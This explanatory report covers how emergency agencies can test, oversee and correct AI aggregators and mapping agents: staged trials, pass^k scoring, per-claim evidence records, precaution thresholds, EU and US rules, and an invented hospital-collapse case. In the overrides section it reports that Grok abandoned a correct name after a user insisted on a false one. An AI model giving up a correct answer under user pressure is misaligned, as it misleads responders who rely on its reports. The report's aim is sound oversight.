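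To decide whether an agent can move up, the agency puts it through five stages. In the benchmark stage, the agent does each prepared task several times, and some of the tasks are impossible with the data provided. In the replay stage, it receives the requests and images from a past emergency, and the agency compares its maps with those that analysts delivered at the time. The agent then runs during live emergencies without anyone acting on its output, while staff record how often it agrees with analysts and how much time it would have saved. In supervised use, its maps go through normal quality control, and the agency counts the rejections and the work needed to correct them. In conditional use, the agent may act alone on minor tasks, such as discarding cloudy images, but loses that permission if its performance slips. Each agency sets its own pass marks.

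One of the measures, written pass^k, is the probability that an agent gets the same task right in all of k independent runs. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time on each run has a 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, chance of being right five times in a row. To estimate pass^k from n runs, c of them correct, the agency calculates

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c correct runs) / (ways to choose k of all n runs)

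With nine correct runs out of ten and k = 5, the estimate is 126/252, or 50 percent. It is rough for a single task, but for an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task, the average over many tasks would be close to 59 percent.

Accuracy of 90 percent can also mean that an agent always gets 90 of 100 tasks right and always fails the other 10. Its average pass^5, the chance of getting a task right in all five runs, would then also be 90 percent. During an emergency, running an agent several times and comparing the answers would expose an inconsistent agent, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.

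An agency could replay a past emergency through an aggregator by giving it the posts in their original order and reading its summary after 30 minutes, two hours and a day. Kumar advises agencies to compare a tool's figures with official reports from the same day, to judge it against professional reports of the same type rather than a perfect score, and to ask which inputs the tool used. The agency should choose an emergency that happened after the model's training, because otherwise the training data may include the outcome. The archive will also lack posts that people deleted. Silent running avoids both problems, but the agency has to wait for an emergency.

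This protocol is untested. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only the operator and collaborator levels, and that no agent has formally passed even the benchmark stage, because none of the tests they reviewed reports both pass^k and abstention. The leading models of late 2026 might well pass, but an agency can't know until somebody runs the tests. A county office with one employee could hardly do this alone, so it would make more sense for a state or national body to test each product and publish the results.

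### A record for each claim

During the emergency, staff need to see what supports a claim before they act on it. Suppose an aggregator reports that the east wing of a hospital has collapsed. A record of that claim, 28 minutes after the earthquake, could look like this:

| Field | Entry at 14:28 |
|---|---|
| Claim | East wing of the hospital has collapsed |
| Original source | Written post by a visitor, with a link and a way to contact her |
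| Time | Posted at 14:06; time of the event not stated |
| Place | East side of the hospital; writer's position unknown |
| Independent origins | One; 38 copies and one old photograph set aside |
| Contrary reports | None, but nobody has reported seeing the wing intact |
| Last check | 14:28, dispatcher called the switchboard, no answer |
| Expiry | 14:45, or when a crew reports from the hospital |

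Software can fill in most of these fields, but it should be able to enter "unknown" for the number of independent origins, because a guess would look like a finding. The entry for the last check should include what evidence someone obtained, not just the word "verified".

An expired claim should be treated as unknown, not false. For example, a road closed because of a reported bridge collapse should stay closed after the report expires, until somebody has looked at the bridge.

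The case for each field is stronger than the case for the record as a whole. Language models give too much weight to copies, which is a good reason to count origins, and the Haiti volunteers could recover missing details because they had kept phone numbers. The evidence that visible contradictions make readers more careful is weaker. *A toolbox to deal with misinformation in disaster risk management* (Vicari, Komendatova and colleagues, 2025) recommends that crisis messages include the hazard, area, time and source, which overlap with several fields. None of this shows that dispatchers make better decisions with such records.

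Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2025), in *Smart Alerts for Complex Risks*, suggest matching the wording of public alerts to the AI's confidence and checking its signals against several kinds of data. They illustrate this conceptual proposal with an earlier system that detected floods in Thailand from tweets. Checking against other data is sensible, but wording alerts by the model's confidence would be risky unless the agency had measured how well calibrated the model was.

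Filling in a record for all 200 claims in an hour would take too long. Staff can fill in records only for claims that someone is about to act on, and list the rest with links to the original posts.

### Precautions and confirmation

How thoroughly a claim needs to be checked depends on the action it would trigger. Before an emergency, an agency can sort its common actions by how much harm they do if the claim is false, how easily staff can undo them, and how much harm a delay would cause. Acting is justified when the probability that the claim is true exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the harm from acting on a false claim and L is the harm from not acting on a true one. A commander can therefore often justify a precaution on one unconfirmed post if the precaution would do little harm should the post be false.

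Staff should take reversible precautions at once and check the AI picture while these are in force, as Hendy described Network Rail doing with unconfirmed reports of damage. They might close a bridge, slow trains, put a crew on standby or send stable patients to another hospital. Each precaution needs someone responsible for ending it once there is evidence that the place is safe.

Responders should normally wait for independent confirmation before taking high-risk or irreversible actions, such as moving the only rescue crew, evacuating intensive care or publicly naming a suspect. One good source, such as an engineer at the hospital, can be enough and is better confirmation than ten more posts.

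This rule needs an exception for emergencies in which waiting would remove most of the benefit of acting. A coastal evacuation is expensive, but it can't wait until somebody sees the tsunami. The commander should therefore set a deadline for the decision and, if no confirmation has arrived by then, decide based on the current estimates of the probability and the harms.

Small precautions can add up to a large harm. Closing one of a town's four bridges causes a detour, but closing all of them may cut off the hospital, so someone has to keep track of all the closures together. A hoaxer who learns that any picture of damage stops trains can also stop them every night by sending one. Checking pictures faster is a better way to limit that harm than ignoring them, because the next one may be real.

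The distinction between precaution and confirmation follows from the theory and resembles established railway practice, but no trial has shown how many lives or staff hours it saves in an emergency.

### Overrides and corrections

Marking a claim as disputed should be easier than clearing the mark. Any analyst, dispatcher or crew member should be able to add the mark, and everyone using the claim should see it immediately. Only the incident commander or a named deputy should be able to clear the mark or withdraw a claim that others are acting on. If the commander is out of contact, the deputy needs authority to do either without waiting.

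The person who overrides a claim should enter the reason in the record instead of arguing with the AI until it changes its answer. Grok abandoned a correct name after the Bondi attack because a user insisted on a false one. The software should also be unable to restore a withdrawn claim merely because more copies of it have arrived.

A correction has to reach the people who acted on the error, so the system should keep a list of everyone who received the claim. The correction should state what was wrong, what staff now know and what the recipient should do. Crews should confirm they received it, and someone should phone those who don't. Agencies can write most of it in advance, but Hawaii's agency had not done this before its false missile alert.

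The system also has to correct any later summary that used the claim. Otherwise the next day's report may list patients as missing from a hospital wing that did not collapse. These arrangements are inexpensive, but the evidence for them comes from individual failures like Hawaii's, not from comparisons of procedures.

### A reported hospital collapse

In the invented hospital case, the earthquake strikes at 14:00. At 14:20 the aggregator displays "The east wing of the hospital has collapsed, according to 40 posts." The town's only heavy rescue team is digging at an apartment block, where it has heard a voice.

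The duty officer can send stable patients to a second hospital ten minutes farther away, which does little harm and takes one radio message to reverse. If the rescue team moves, the person under the apartment block could die. Suppose the officer judges that failing to help people trapped in the hospital would be one and a half times as bad as moving the team when no one is trapped there. The officer would then move the team if the probability that people are trapped in the hospital is above 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 percent.

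| Time | What staff learn | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | The AI cites 40 posts | Redirects stable patients, warns the rescue team's leader, and asks for a trace of the posts, a call to the hospital and a visit by the nearest free ambulance crew |
| 14:25 | The posts have two originals: a written post and a photograph from an earthquake years ago | Leaves the rescue team at the apartment block |
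| 14:28 | The hospital's switchboard does not answer | Asks the analyst to message the writer |
| 14:32 | The writer saw a wall fall but could not see the floors behind it | Changes the claim to "outer wall fell, condition of the wing unknown" |
| 14:38 | The ambulance crew finds two people injured by the wall; the wing's floors are standing | Sends a second ambulance and an engineer, and tells the rescue team that it is not needed |
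| 14:42 | All recipients but one confirm the correction | Phones the last one, a volunteer group driving to the hospital with digging equipment |
| 14:50 | The volunteers have turned back | Keeps stable patients away until the engineer has inspected the wing |

If the wing had a 3 percent chance of collapsing in such an earthquake, and the written post is eight times as likely after a collapse as without one, the post raises the probability of collapse to 20 percent. The old photograph adds almost no evidence, because someone could recirculate it whether or not the wing had fallen. If the officer had mistaken the photograph for a second independent witness, the estimate would have been 66 percent, and the rescue team would have left the apartment block.

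The unanswered call is weak evidence of a collapse, because telephone networks are often overloaded after an earthquake. If a call would fail 90 percent of the time with the wing collapsed and 60 percent of the time with it standing, the probability of a collapse rises to 27 percent, which is still below the threshold for moving the team.

The claim turned out to be partly true. If an analyst had marked it as false at 14:25, after finding the old photograph, they might have cancelled the ambulance crew's visit and left two injured people without help.

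The officer was lucky that a crew could reach the hospital in 18 minutes. If every road had been blocked, the record would have expired at 14:45 with the probability at about 27 percent. The officer would then have had to decide without confirmation and, given these numbers, would have left the team where it was.

### After the emergency

An agency can learn how well the system worked by checking a random sample of its claims, whether or not anyone complained about them. The sample has to be fairly large, because if an analyst checks 60 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5 percent. Claims about deaths, rescues and hospitals need a separate sample, because a general sample may contain only two or three of them.

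To find omissions, the agency needs its own list of affected places, calls and rescues to compare with the summaries. It should also count how often staff rejected a correct claim.

The agency should use the results to decide what the system may do next time. Angelidis and colleagues would move an agent down a level if it fails. A new version of the underlying model is a good reason to repeat the tests, and the agency can keep the posts, with their timestamps, for a future replay. Kumar warns that AI drafts can repeat phone numbers and email addresses from posts, so staff should screen for personal data before sharing drafts or archives.

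### What written rules require

The European Union's AI Act classifies some emergency software as high-risk. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch first responders or set priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this to examples:

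| System | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | High-risk, even though people make the decision |
| Detects new trending topics on social media, with no link to dispatch | Outside this category |
| Combines data from responders, drones and sensors for a commander, without ranking patients | Within the category, but exempt |

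An aggregator that only describes an emergency may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while the same software with a feature that recommends where to send crews would probably fall under them. The exemption in the last row is for tools that present existing facts in a structured way. But turning 40 posts into "the wing has collapsed" requires a judgment about what the facts are, and that sentence could affect where a rescue team goes as easily as a recommendation could. The draft examples do not clearly settle such a case.

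A final answer on which AI systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act may take years. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines.

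The high-risk rules do not yet apply either. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules will apply to emergency dispatch and the other uses listed in the same annex from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards were still in development that month.

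The draft guidelines exempt systems already in service by the start date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy). A public dispatch centre that installs a system now and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it until then without meeting the requirements.

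Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must, among other things, be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so one person may approve an AI dispatch recommendation.

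In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the Biden administration's AI rules for federal agencies with a memorandum that sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This category includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about health and safety, according to ML Strategies (2025). *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a legal alert, lists minimum practices including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuous monitoring, staff training and human oversight. Agencies had 365 days to document these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver. Agencies must pause or stop high-impact uses that do not comply, according to National Law Review.

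These rules would probably cover a federal agency that sends rescue crews on the basis of an AI summary. Whether they apply is more debatable if officials describe the summary as background reading. Friedler and Selbst (2026) explain in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the rules apply only to the federal government, so they do not bind the county offices that run most local operations centres.

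Kumar cites guidance from the UN's OCHA that describes a situation report as a dated, attributed document. Kumar concludes that an AI draft should not circulate under an agency's name, and that reviewers should check its figures, dates and sources instead of its headings. Kumar did not test this advice with practitioners, but it fits the finding that the drafts covered the expected topics while missing most official figures.

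Satellite maps already go through stricter checks. Angelidis and colleagues cite the manual of the EU's Copernicus emergency service, under which both the provider and an independent body check the quality of rapid maps. They suggest putting AI-made maps through the same process, which requires each map to come with its image dates, tools and intermediate results. An agency could do something similar for text by asking people outside the team that runs the aggregator to check a sample of its claims.

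### The cost in time

Checks take time that an emergency may not allow. In the hospital case, they would have delayed the rescue team by 18 minutes if the wing had really collapsed, and people could have died in that time. Because delays can be fatal, Angelidis and colleagues oversimplify when they reply to a similar objection that declining a request causes a delay of minutes, whereas a confident wrong map can lead to deaths.

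It is better to compare both mistakes. At 20 percent, if the officer had sent the team immediately, it would have abandoned the apartment block for nothing in about four cases out of five. If the team had been idle at its station, sending it would have done far less harm, and the officer should have sent it before checking.

Agencies can also reduce the delay by starting the slowest check first. The officer asked for an ambulance crew at 14:20, while the analyst was still tracing posts. An officer working alone should usually radio the crew before opening any posts, because the request takes a minute and the crew can travel while the officer reads.

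### When review becomes a formality

Angelidis and colleagues argue that human oversight of a long chain of AI steps becomes rubber-stamping unless people have evidence and uncertainty to check. Showing the evidence helps only if people use it, and most participants in one experiment never opened a link.

A provider can warn staff about automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, without making them any better at catching errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective.

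An agency can test its oversight directly by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many the staff catch. If they catch eight of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 64 percent, so the agency should repeat the exercise. The planted errors should include omissions and persuasive copies as well as wrong numbers. Staff will expect errors during an exercise, so they will probably catch fewer on an ordinary night, but planting false claims in a live emergency would be too dangerous.

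Approval times are another warning sign. An officer who approves 200 claims in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each, which isn't enough to read the sources. The agency should then reduce the number of claims that need approval or add staff, since telling the officer to be more careful won't give them more time.

Jitkajornwanich and Kee describe having people and the AI analyse the situation separately, then combining their results before anyone sends a message. This could catch omissions that approval misses, but it takes the most staff. An agency could use it for a few questions, such as which hospitals are still working, and have an analyst find the answers by phone before looking at the AI's summary.

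Some safeguards do not depend on anyone's attention. For instance, the agency could block the software from stating a claim as fact when the claim has only one independent origin. The software would instead write "one visitor reports that the east wing has collapsed", which keeps the warning visible without presenting it as confirmed. This safeguard will still fail if the software mistakes a copy of a report for a second witness's account, so the agency should include reworded copies in its tests.
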